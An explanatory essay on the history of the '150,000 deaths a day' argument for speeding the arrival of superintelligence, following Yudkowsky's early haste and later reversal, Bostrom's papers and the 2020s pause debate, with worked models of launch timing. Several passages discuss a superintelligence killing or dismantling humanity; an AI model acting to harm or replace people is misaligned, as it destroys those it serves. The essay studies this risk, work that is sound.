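# The "150,000 deaths a day" argument for hastening the Singularity

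## The early case: every day of delay costs that day's dead

The "150,000 deaths a day" argument is a moral argument for creating smarter-than-human intelligence as soon as possible. Around 2000, about 150,000 people died each day. If a machine far more intelligent than any person could end death, then roughly that many more people would die for each day its arrival was delayed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, brought up the number several times between 1998 and 2001. He later decided that safety had to come before speed, and people who oppose slowing AI down now use the argument against him.

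Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point past which nobody can extrapolate. Yudkowsky at first used the word to mean the creation of such an intelligence through technology. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about, rather than someone who merely expects it. Most Singularitarians came from transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, including the limit on lifespan. In July 2000 they gained an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit built around Yudkowsky's work and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

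### The premises and the number

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and each death is a serious loss.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would end most death.
3. Effort now brings superintelligence sooner.
4. When it comes, it will turn out well for the people then alive.

It follows that a day gained saves about a day's dead.

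The figure of 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year, was about right for 2000, when some 6.1 billion people were alive and about nine in every thousand died each year. The toll has grown since then because there are more people and more of them are old. United Nations estimates for the mid-2020s come to about 62 million deaths a year, or 170,000 a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that daily figure in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

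By a common estimate, about two-thirds of these deaths come from ageing, through conditions such as heart disease, most cancers and dementia that rarely kill the young. A cure for ageing alone would therefore have saved roughly 100,000 of the 150,000 people who died each day. Yudkowsky's goal was broader. The *Principles* list child abuse, poverty, torture, tyranny and old age, and Yudkowsky wrote there of working to stop "All of it. Permanently." The full daily figure is the right one for that goal, but the argument then needs a much stronger assumption about what superintelligence can do.

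That premise rested on two ideas, the first of which was a view of what intelligence is. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a mailing-list post of 3 December, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted a definition of smartness as a measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By that definition, a problem that no human doctor has solved may be easy for another kind of mind.

The other was an argument about speed, from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once AIs as capable as people do the work, the first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year by the calendar, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to

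2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so on paper an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. Physics would stop the series somewhere, and the model leaves out everything that faster thinking does not speed up, such as building factories or waiting for the result of a medical trial. But if it is even roughly right, little time separates the first human-level AI from a mind that could cure ageing, and most people alive at the start would live to benefit.

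The moral side of the argument also requires that every death count the same. Only then can someone add up the dead and treat the total as a reason for haste. In December 2001, on a mailing list where people had been writing about their dead parents, Yudkowsky (2001) said in *Re: Thoughts on death* that he intended to keep all four of his grandparents alive. A reader asked whether this was limited to his own family. He answered that of course it was not, because 150,000 people died every day, each as real as the parents the others were mourning, and other people's attachments were worth exactly as much as his own.

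### Where the number appears

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* on 18 November 1996 and quoted its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible". But the announcement does not include the death count, and it presents the essay as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible smarter beings would be. Yudkowsky revised the text for years, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) dates from 27 May 2001. A line about daily deaths taken from that version is good evidence of what he thought in 2001 but weak evidence of what he thought in 1996, especially since he said in September 1998 that he had got "large chunks" of the original wrong.

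A similar caution applies to the *Principles*, which are dated 1 January 2000 but which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001. The sentence "Every day, 150,000 humans die" appears in a passage about why anyone should want the Singularity, not when it should happen. The argument against delay comes in a separate passage, on humanity's chances of survival, and includes no number. Yudkowsky asked what the point would be of putting the Singularity off to a later generation. Humanity would face the same "fundamental options" after the wait, and in the meantime old age would kill many people who might otherwise have lived to see the Singularity. He mentioned his grandparents here too.

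Together, the two passages give the whole case, which depends mostly on the claim that delay would not alter the options. If waiting leaves the odds of a good outcome unchanged, it only adds deaths, and even one day's deaths are reason enough not to wait. But if waiting improves the odds, someone has to compare the lives lost in the meantime with the lives made safer, and the answer could go either way.

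Yudkowsky gave two reasons for thinking that delay would not help. The first was that any species that survives long enough will eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards it has, so nobody can avoid the choice for good. That may well be true, but the odds could still depend on when the choice comes. The second was that serious delay would take coercion, which would worsen the odds by pushing the key technologies into secret projects, "probably by rogue states or terrorists". This is an empirical claim about what bans do, and Yudkowsky supported it mainly by analogy with nuclear weapons. He thought that refusing to develop them in the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler.

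### The other reason for speed

Much of the early urgency came from fear of a catastrophic war rather than from concern about people dying of old age. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to lead quickly to a war that could sterilise the planet. He thought somebody would sooner or later create "either a superweapon or a superintelligence", and wanted the superintelligence to come first because an intelligence can at least have a conscience. People now call this kind of danger existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

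*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) based its timetable on the danger from other technologies. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, getting better at redesign each time. The target date was 2010, preferably 2005. Yudkowsky presented these years as the probable deadline for reaching the Singularity ahead of "other, more destructive technologies", not as forecasts, and summarized the strategy as "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so rules out the Singularity for ever. A war with billions of dead would "probably count as at least a partial failure", so he gave some weight to the survival of people now alive, but ranked it some way below keeping the Singularity possible.

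The *Plan* also describes how effort now could bring superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky wanted an open-source AI architecture, an industry that would grow around it as fast as the early Web had, and a nonprofit to fund the first prototype and the final stage of the work. He expected the nonprofit to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He thought a group of that size could probably reach superintelligence given unlimited time, and that extra money would speed up the work. He also wanted Singularitarians to be ready to fight regulation of AI research, or to evade it if it passed. After SIAI was founded in July 2000, he marked much of this as obsolete because he now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed.

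The years 2005 and 2010 both passed without a superintelligence or a nanotechnological war. That counts against his sense of how far a handful of programmers could move the date of the Singularity, and the daily-deaths argument depends on somebody being able to move it. If a year of SIAI's work brought the Singularity forward by an hour, it saved about 6,000 lives. That would still be an excellent return on a few salaries, but far fewer lives than bringing it forward by a year would save.

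The two reasons for speed are easy to confuse because in 2000 both supported the same course. The argument from daily deaths applies equally at all times, since a day's delay means the same number of deaths in a peaceful decade as in a dangerous one. The race with nanotechnology has a deadline, so speed matters enormously before it and hardly at all if the danger recedes. If slowing down would make extinction less likely, someone who hurries only to avoid extinction should slow down, while someone who hurries to prevent the daily deaths would first have to be shown that the added safety is worth the lives lost to delay.

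### What Yudkowsky told Bostrom

In late 1998 Yudkowsky had to say which of the two reasons was his, during an argument with Nick Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, had suggested that if it is morally better for people now alive to survive into the world after the Singularity, this should affect when and how hard anyone pushes for it. Yudkowsky replied that if the survival of present people really was the moral thing, the minds that existed after the Singularity would recognize this and act on it, so humans need not plan for it. He then guessed at what Bostrom might have in mind, asking whether he meant that they should push harder "given that 150,000 people die every day".

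Bostrom granted that the deaths were a consideration, but said they should be seen in the context of all the sentient beings that had ever died or might yet live. One day's deaths are very few compared with that total. His position is close to what philosophers call the impersonal view, which counts the future lives of people who may never exist.

Bostrom had also considered a hypothetical case in which postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically raise the chance that everyone survives it. He felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right. Yudkowsky replied that for him it would depend on how the wait affected the chance of there being a Singularity. He did not "morally care when the Singularity happens", so long as it came within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already gone fifteen billion years without one, he argued, and he would always choose a better chance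 of a Singularity over an earlier date. He was in a "tearing hurry" because the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out. He also said that delay hurts everyone and, as a personal preference, that he would like his grandparents to make it.

This is very hard to reconcile with the daily-deaths argument. At 55 million deaths a year, a thousand-year delay would mean 55 billion deaths, and Yudkowsky was saying that he could morally accept a delay that long.

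Bostrom's case is stronger than his wording suggests. He called a year's wait a "relatively small price", and on the figures for 2000 it meant about 55 million deaths among some six billion people, or a little under 1 percent. Even for someone who counts only the people then alive, the wait would be worthwhile if it raised everyone's chance of survival by more than about one percentage point. But Bostrom had no evidence that a year would raise it even that much, and Yudkowsky thought there was "a far better chance that delay makes things much, much worse".

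This stemmed from a disagreement about whether very intelligent minds are good. Bostrom was not at all certain that they are, because some highly intelligent people are very wicked, and a mind can recognise what is right without being moved to do it. He therefore wanted time to "fine-tune the goal systems" of the superintelligences, so that they would be moral and also kind to humans. Yudkowsky asked why Bostrom would not leave the moral obligations to the superintelligences themselves, and called the attempt to impose human guesses on them futile and fatal. He conceded that there would be "a REAL problem" if such minds turned out not to be bound by morality, and saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". This is alarming for anyone who wants to save the 150,000, because the trial would risk everyone's life.

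Yudkowsky (1998) was franker still in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of 7 September. He wrote that he was still sure the superintelligences would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and said that the chances of these outcomes could range from 0 to 90 percent without much affecting his dedication. When somebody in the same discussion raised a slower route, he answered in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he could not "rely on the world surviving that long". A person whose commitment would survive a 90 percent chance that everyone dies is not pursuing the Singularity mainly to save lives. The later *Principles* still say that a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", though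 a much less attractive one than a Singularity that people survive.

### "Constant since the first day"

Two years after the exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky gave a different account of himself. Somebody on a mailing list had written that he did not care what became of humanity so long as it lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence. Another member objected that Yudkowsky surely did care about the people living now. Yudkowsky (2001) thanked this member in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, a reply dated 16 January and signed as a research fellow of SIAI. He listed three points that had "remained constant since the first day I heard the word 'Singularity'". The first was that "one of the primary moral drivers" was to stop the 150,000 deaths a day worldwide. The second was that humanity and the Singularity had no conflict of interest.

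The point about conflict of interest does not fit the September 1998 message, in which the superintelligences might need everyone's atoms. The point about the death rate is just about consistent with what Yudkowsky told Bostrom, since a person can see the deaths as a reason to want the Singularity and still think the date hardly matters. But it reads like the recollection of someone whose views had by then settled on saving people, and the 1998 posts are better evidence of what he thought at the time.

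By the summer of 2001, Yudkowsky was certainly talking as if the date of the Singularity mattered to particular people. In *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, posted on 10 July, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list that anyone under forty had "a cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age, and that he worried about whether his grandparents would make it. Another list member replied that he really did not see this.

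In his January 2001 message, Yudkowsky also listed positions he had changed. He now expected the Singularity in 2008 instead of 2025. By the logic of the daily toll, arriving seventeen years earlier would save more than 900 million lives. He had also moved from "NO" to "YES" on whether making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort. He called the result of that effort Friendly AI, an AI that its makers deliberately design to be good for people. If friendliness takes extra work, it also takes time, and someone who skips that work can launch too early. Bostrom had asked for a year or two for that work.

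## Yudkowsky's reversal: safety before speed

Yudkowsky took nearly two more years to decide that work on friendliness had to come before speed. He told the story in a series of blog posts from September and October 2008, which are now on the forum LessWrong. In them he calls his former selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on. He wrote the posts to teach lessons about reasoning, and he admits that he can't stand rereading his old work and isn't sure what order things happened in. Messages from the time are better evidence for the dates, but the posts give the fullest account of why he changed his mind, and the messages mostly fit it.

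### Why safety used to cost nothing

In the 1990s Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs his argument from 1997. If life had no meaning, every outcome was worth zero, so that possibility gave no reason to prefer one option to another and could be ignored. He could therefore assume that life had a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so somebody should build a mind that could. He reasoned that anyone who objected that such a mind might wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was no worse than anything else.

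Yudkowsky assumed without good reason that a truth about what ought to happen would move any mind that understood it, and that whatever moved all such minds would be what people mean by "right". Bostrom had objected in 1998 that a mind can know what is right and not act on it.

As long as Yudkowsky believed the argument, haste made sense. If every sufficiently intelligent mind arrives at the correct morality, careful and sloppy designs lead to the same result, and spending more time on the design doesn't improve it. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes his aim from 1996 to 2000 as getting "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He also recalls assuming that all progress towards one was good "without a hint of danger", but this slightly oversimplifies his position. By September 1998 he had seen the danger and didn't treat it as a reason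 to slow down.

Counting the deaths caused by delay was a familiar way of arguing about medicine. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. In 2008 he still thought this was a fair complaint. The daily-deaths argument applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. But a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, while nobody could withdraw a hostile superintelligence, so the comparison is only useful to someone who already thinks the AI will be safe.

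### Friendly AI as a backup plan

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to fund something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it failed to discover one for itself.

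By January 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that making an AI friendly might take extra effort, but he still named the daily deaths as a main reason for wanting the Singularity. He changed his designs and remained in a hurry. He had responded to a new concern in a similar way in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. When other technophiles talked about unbreakable walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. He then realised that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. Until then he had thought that "only individual lives were at stake in the future". He concluded that the world needed to go "full steam ahead on AI", which was already his plan, though he now had a different reason for it.

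On 30 April 2001 Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied with some arithmetic about existential risk. Suppose that trying to stop a technology has a 1 percent chance of removing all the risk and a 99 percent chance of leaving the world with a 60 percent risk, perhaps because rogue groups develop it in secret. The overall risk is then

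0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

about three times the 20 percent risk that he supposed for going ahead. The sum is correct, but he made up the percentages to illustrate a point. If holding back would cut the 20 percent to 10, the same method favours holding back. Yudkowsky told Leitl that he was asking too much unless he could explain why slowing down reduces risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases it. By this stage he was defending speed on grounds of extinction risk alone, and the daily deaths do not come up in the message.

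The detailed explanation was in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI, which the Singularity Institute released that June. Yudkowsky now counted AI itself among the existential risks. He noted that "badly programmed superintelligence" ranked fourth of eleven by probability on Bostrom's list of sudden ways humanity could go extinct. He also told designers to assume that they would have to get friendliness right the first time, without any unrecoverable errors.

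He still saw little to gain from waiting, partly because computing power grows every year. The more of it there is, the less skill it takes to build an AI, until somebody might create one by accident. But making an AI friendly stays just as hard. This is a good reason to start safety research early, but it is a reason to launch early only if that research is nearly finished.

Yudkowsky expected friendliness to need fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude", so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. Much of his case for carrying on at speed depended on that estimate. Doing friendliness properly delays a project by a few months if it is a tenth of the work, but may put the project years behind a careless one if it is the harder part.

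### "I knew I had to stop"

Yudkowsky lost his remaining confidence in 2002, by his account because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces intricate designs without foresight. For the story, he needed a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen, along with whatever events led up to it. He explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that thinking about all three gave him the general idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

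An AI of this kind has a model that links its possible actions to their outcomes, and a function that ranks those outcomes. With a different ranking, the same AI would pursue a different future just as competently. Improving the model does not improve the ranking. Yudkowsky then realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run".

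The early case for haste assumed that superintelligence would turn out well for the people then alive, and that waiting would not change the odds. Yudkowsky now had to give up both assumptions. If a good outcome depends on somebody specifying the right ranking, and nobody yet knows how, time spent learning how could greatly change the odds.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002 and writes, "I knew I had to stop." He would have to tell people that he was not ready to write code, an admission he says loses an AI researcher a lot of status. When he had argued for full speed, he had considered the risk of a fundamental mistake and judged it worth taking. He now saw that this mistake would have killed him, however good his arguments were. He concluded that the only safe policy for someone as ignorant as he had been was "I will not proceed until I know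 positively that the ground is safe."

Yudkowsky briefly addresses the daily deaths in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. His younger self had not wanted to slow down "with so many lives at stake". Without denying that delay means more deaths, he replies that an unready design fails no matter how many people need it to work. This is a strong reply to someone with no idea how to make AI safe. It is weaker once the risk is small and known, because a rule that demands certainty gives no way to compare a small remaining risk with a long wait.

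Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, said in the comments that he thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is why a cautious team shouldn't launch an unsafe AI, but a careless team could still launch one first. Yudkowsky admitted that he used to talk about rivals the way Legg did. He suspected that being beaten seemed much more real to AI researchers than killing everyone themselves.

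The date of late 2002 is approximate, and one commenter remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. The change was certainly complete by 29 December 2004, when Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had once been "so mistaken" about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the *Principles*, the *Plan*, *Creating Friendly AI* and all the early messages in which he counted daily deaths.

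### What he kept

Yudkowsky's reversal changed his view of what to do about death, but he still thought death just as bad. His younger brother Yehuda died in 2004, two years after the reversal, and Yudkowsky wrote an essay about it that the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012). The essay describes "the horror of a hundred and fifty thousand sentient beings annihilated every day". Yudkowsky converts the figure to 1.8 lives a second and says that twenty thousand people died while he wrote the essay, which implies that it took him about three hours.

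Kaufman also quotes Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to end ageing. De Grey had never been convinced that losing all of humanity at once would be much worse than losing people at a steady 150,000 a day. The only difference he could see was that steady dying allows for more people in the long run, "but so what?" Kaufman disagreed. He thought having more people in the long run was very good, and that extinction was so bad because all their potential happiness would be lost.

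### A percentage point for ten million years

Bostrom worked out how much that difference matters in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with a much larger version of the daily-deaths argument. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Assuming ten billion people for each star, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 100 trillion possible human lives. That is far more than the 1.8 deaths a second in the daily-deaths argument, and it makes the case for haste look overwhelming.

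Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses a thin slice of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the whole future has a value V, spread evenly over T years. Waiting D years loses about V × D/T. Lowering the chance of extinction by p gains V × p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

D < p × T.

If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, or 0.01, the limit is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom could say that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The limit depends on how long the future lasts but not on the value V, so disputing the figure of 100 trillion lives a second doesn't weaken the argument. By the same formula, with T at a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by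 more than one part in a billion.

A pause gains very little if it only delays the same catastrophe, and it may do more harm than good if the wait creates new dangers, as Yudkowsky feared in 2001. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom put the priority on safety as a rule of thumb, "Maximize the probability of an OK outcome". The rule doesn't always favour going slowly. When Bostrom discussed whether to fund nanotechnology in the same talk, one argument he considered was that superintelligence should come first, because it could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the danger from superintelligence. Yudkowsky had given almost the same reason in 2001 for hurrying. Bostrom warned that a further consideration might well reverse the answer again.

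The larger condition is that the 10-million-year figure assumes an impersonal view of morality. In 2003 Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those now alive. These people enjoy the distant future only if they live to see it, and Bostrom conceded that someone who holds this view has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety. For the people alive in 2000, as in his example from 1998, a percentage point of extra safety was worth a wait of only about one year.

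### "Exactly the same people"

In 2025 Yudkowsky gave an answer that does not rely on future people. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky says in the book's online supplement, on a page called *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that he spent several years as an accelerationist, someone who wants advanced AI sooner and opposes slowing it. He stopped when he recognised that making AI safe "didn't come free".

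Yudkowsky and Soares address the argument in a footnote. They agree that superintelligence could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and ageing, and that delaying it "literally costs lives". They then qualify this, saying that delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". The elderly people an early launch might save would die with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the sick have better options, and that nobody has asked them or their families to accept the gamble.

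The reply assumes a very high chance of catastrophe. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence built now would kill everyone, and suppose that waiting a day does nothing to lower it. At today's toll of about 170,000 deaths, the day's delay then costs an expected

170,000 × (1 − q) lives.

That is 8,500 lives if q is 95 percent and 153,000, nearly the full number, if q is 10 percent. The number falls to zero only if catastrophe is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain, and they acknowledge that people who don't expect a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone have a different disagreement with them. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can still support a delay, but only by showing that the delay would reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths in the meantime.

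## The revival: the argument against AI pauses

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should track all sales of AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His opponents replied with a version of the argument he had used himself in 2001. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, compared him to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in the 1960s wrongly predicted mass famines. It called the letter "ethically ruinous", arguing that holding AI back would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved.

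Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, went further that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and he likened blocking AI that would have saved lives to murder.

Neither text gives a daily death toll or an estimate of when the cures would arrive, so a reader can't work out from them how many deaths a six-month pause would cause. The letter also covered only new systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so drug researchers could have kept using and improving their specialised programs. The argument holds only if there is reason to think that the cures would come from general-purpose AI, the kind the letter proposed to pause.

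### Matthew Barnett's case

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate ordinary work, has supplied that reason. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that did not yet exist. By the same reasoning, AI built only for medicine won't cure ageing by itself. Curing it would take AI that can do most kinds of work, which is also the kind of AI that worries people.

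Barnett mainly argues that large and fairly certain harm to people now alive should outweigh guesses about the distant future, because long-term effects are so hard to predict. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Nobody would accept a devastating war because somebody had calculated that its benefits would exceed its harms over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard.

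The usual answer is that extinction would destroy the whole future, not just the present generation. Barnett replies that this is true of an asteroid, which would leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might build a civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but he would weigh it against what AI could do for those same people. This step is disputable, because a future full of machines may contain nothing that anyone now alive would value. Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological minds can matter morally.

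He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay would not be if it lowered the risk by only one. He estimates that the ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, though at today's rate the figure is closer to 620 million. He favours acceleration because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a pause would hardly change the odds. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve in the same way.

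Barnett's point about prediction is a strong reply to someone whose case rests on trillions of future people, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill the people alive now. To answer them, he has to rely on his low estimate of the risk and on the history of other technologies. That history is a poor guide here, because engineers can learn from a plane crash that kills only the people on board, but no one would be left to learn from the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

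### Bostrom's surgery patient

Barnett was arguing against Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste, which put safety far ahead of speed. Many of Bostrom's readers were therefore shocked when his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mostly favoured speed. The conclusions differ because the 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. Someone with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass may live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up. The operation could kill them at once or give them many more years. Waiting might still be wise if a more skilful surgeon is on the way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom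 answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, and that 170,000 people already die every day.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

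(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence had no effect on ageing and added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's formula would put the limit at 33 percent. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the 3200s as much as next year. Bostrom later adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and applying it to the go/no-go choice lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent, a risk most people would still find appalling.

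Hardly anyone in the debate faces this choice, either. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The model is a good answer to someone who would give up superintelligence forever because of a 10 percent risk, but we can't use it to decide whether to wait five years.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Call the risk at the start p₀, and suppose that it shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, so that after t years it is

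P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt).

For a fall of 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105. People die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Waiting makes sense as long as the safety gained in another year is worth more than the lives lost in it. On these assumptions the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With safety progress at 10 percent a year, that is a risk of about 19 percent. If the risk starts lower, then under the model, the best choice is to launch immediately. The waits below come from the formula, for three rates of safety progress.

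| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

In the column for an initial risk of 50 percent, slower safety progress oddly lengthens the best wait at first, then eliminates it. When safety improves by half each year, the best wait is about four years, because the work is soon done. When it improves by 10 percent a year, the best wait is nine years. But when it improves by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. With no safety progress at all, the best choice is to launch at once even at a risk of 95 percent.

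These waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which has to be about 2.5 percent a year to give people an average of 40 more years of life. For today's population that is about 200 million deaths a year, or more than 550,000 a day, over three times the 170,000 he quotes. Death rates are actually low for most people now and climb as they age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate of people now alive lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years, which favours the people asking for a pause.

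### What else moves the date

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two and a half years. Discounting shortens the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because an impatient person then wants the better life sooner.

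Most people also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this with a standard curve from economics and takes its steepness, 0.26, from studies of how people value health. On that curve alone, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than the 35 times given by a simple count of years. This makes the waits longer, but not dramatically.

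Giving priority to the worst-off, by contrast, shortens the best wait. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live long enough to benefit from better odds. Someone could object that a person who dies at seventy has had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects the premise. He thinks people lose interest in extra years because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

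A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would change the answer much more. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because that wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Anyone who thinks ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, could do this therefore has a reason to wait. Bostrom treats this case as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

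### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a more detailed model, which separates the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from any pause before its full deployment. He expects only moderate safety progress while the system is being built, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the finished one will be like. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He supposes that progress would then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower for several more years, followed by a long period of little improvement.

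If safety improves on that schedule, the best time to pause is just after the system is ready, often for a few months or a few years. It can even be better to hurry through the building stage to reach the period when safety work is more productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his examples, the launch comes 3.7 years ahead of a default timetable of five years.

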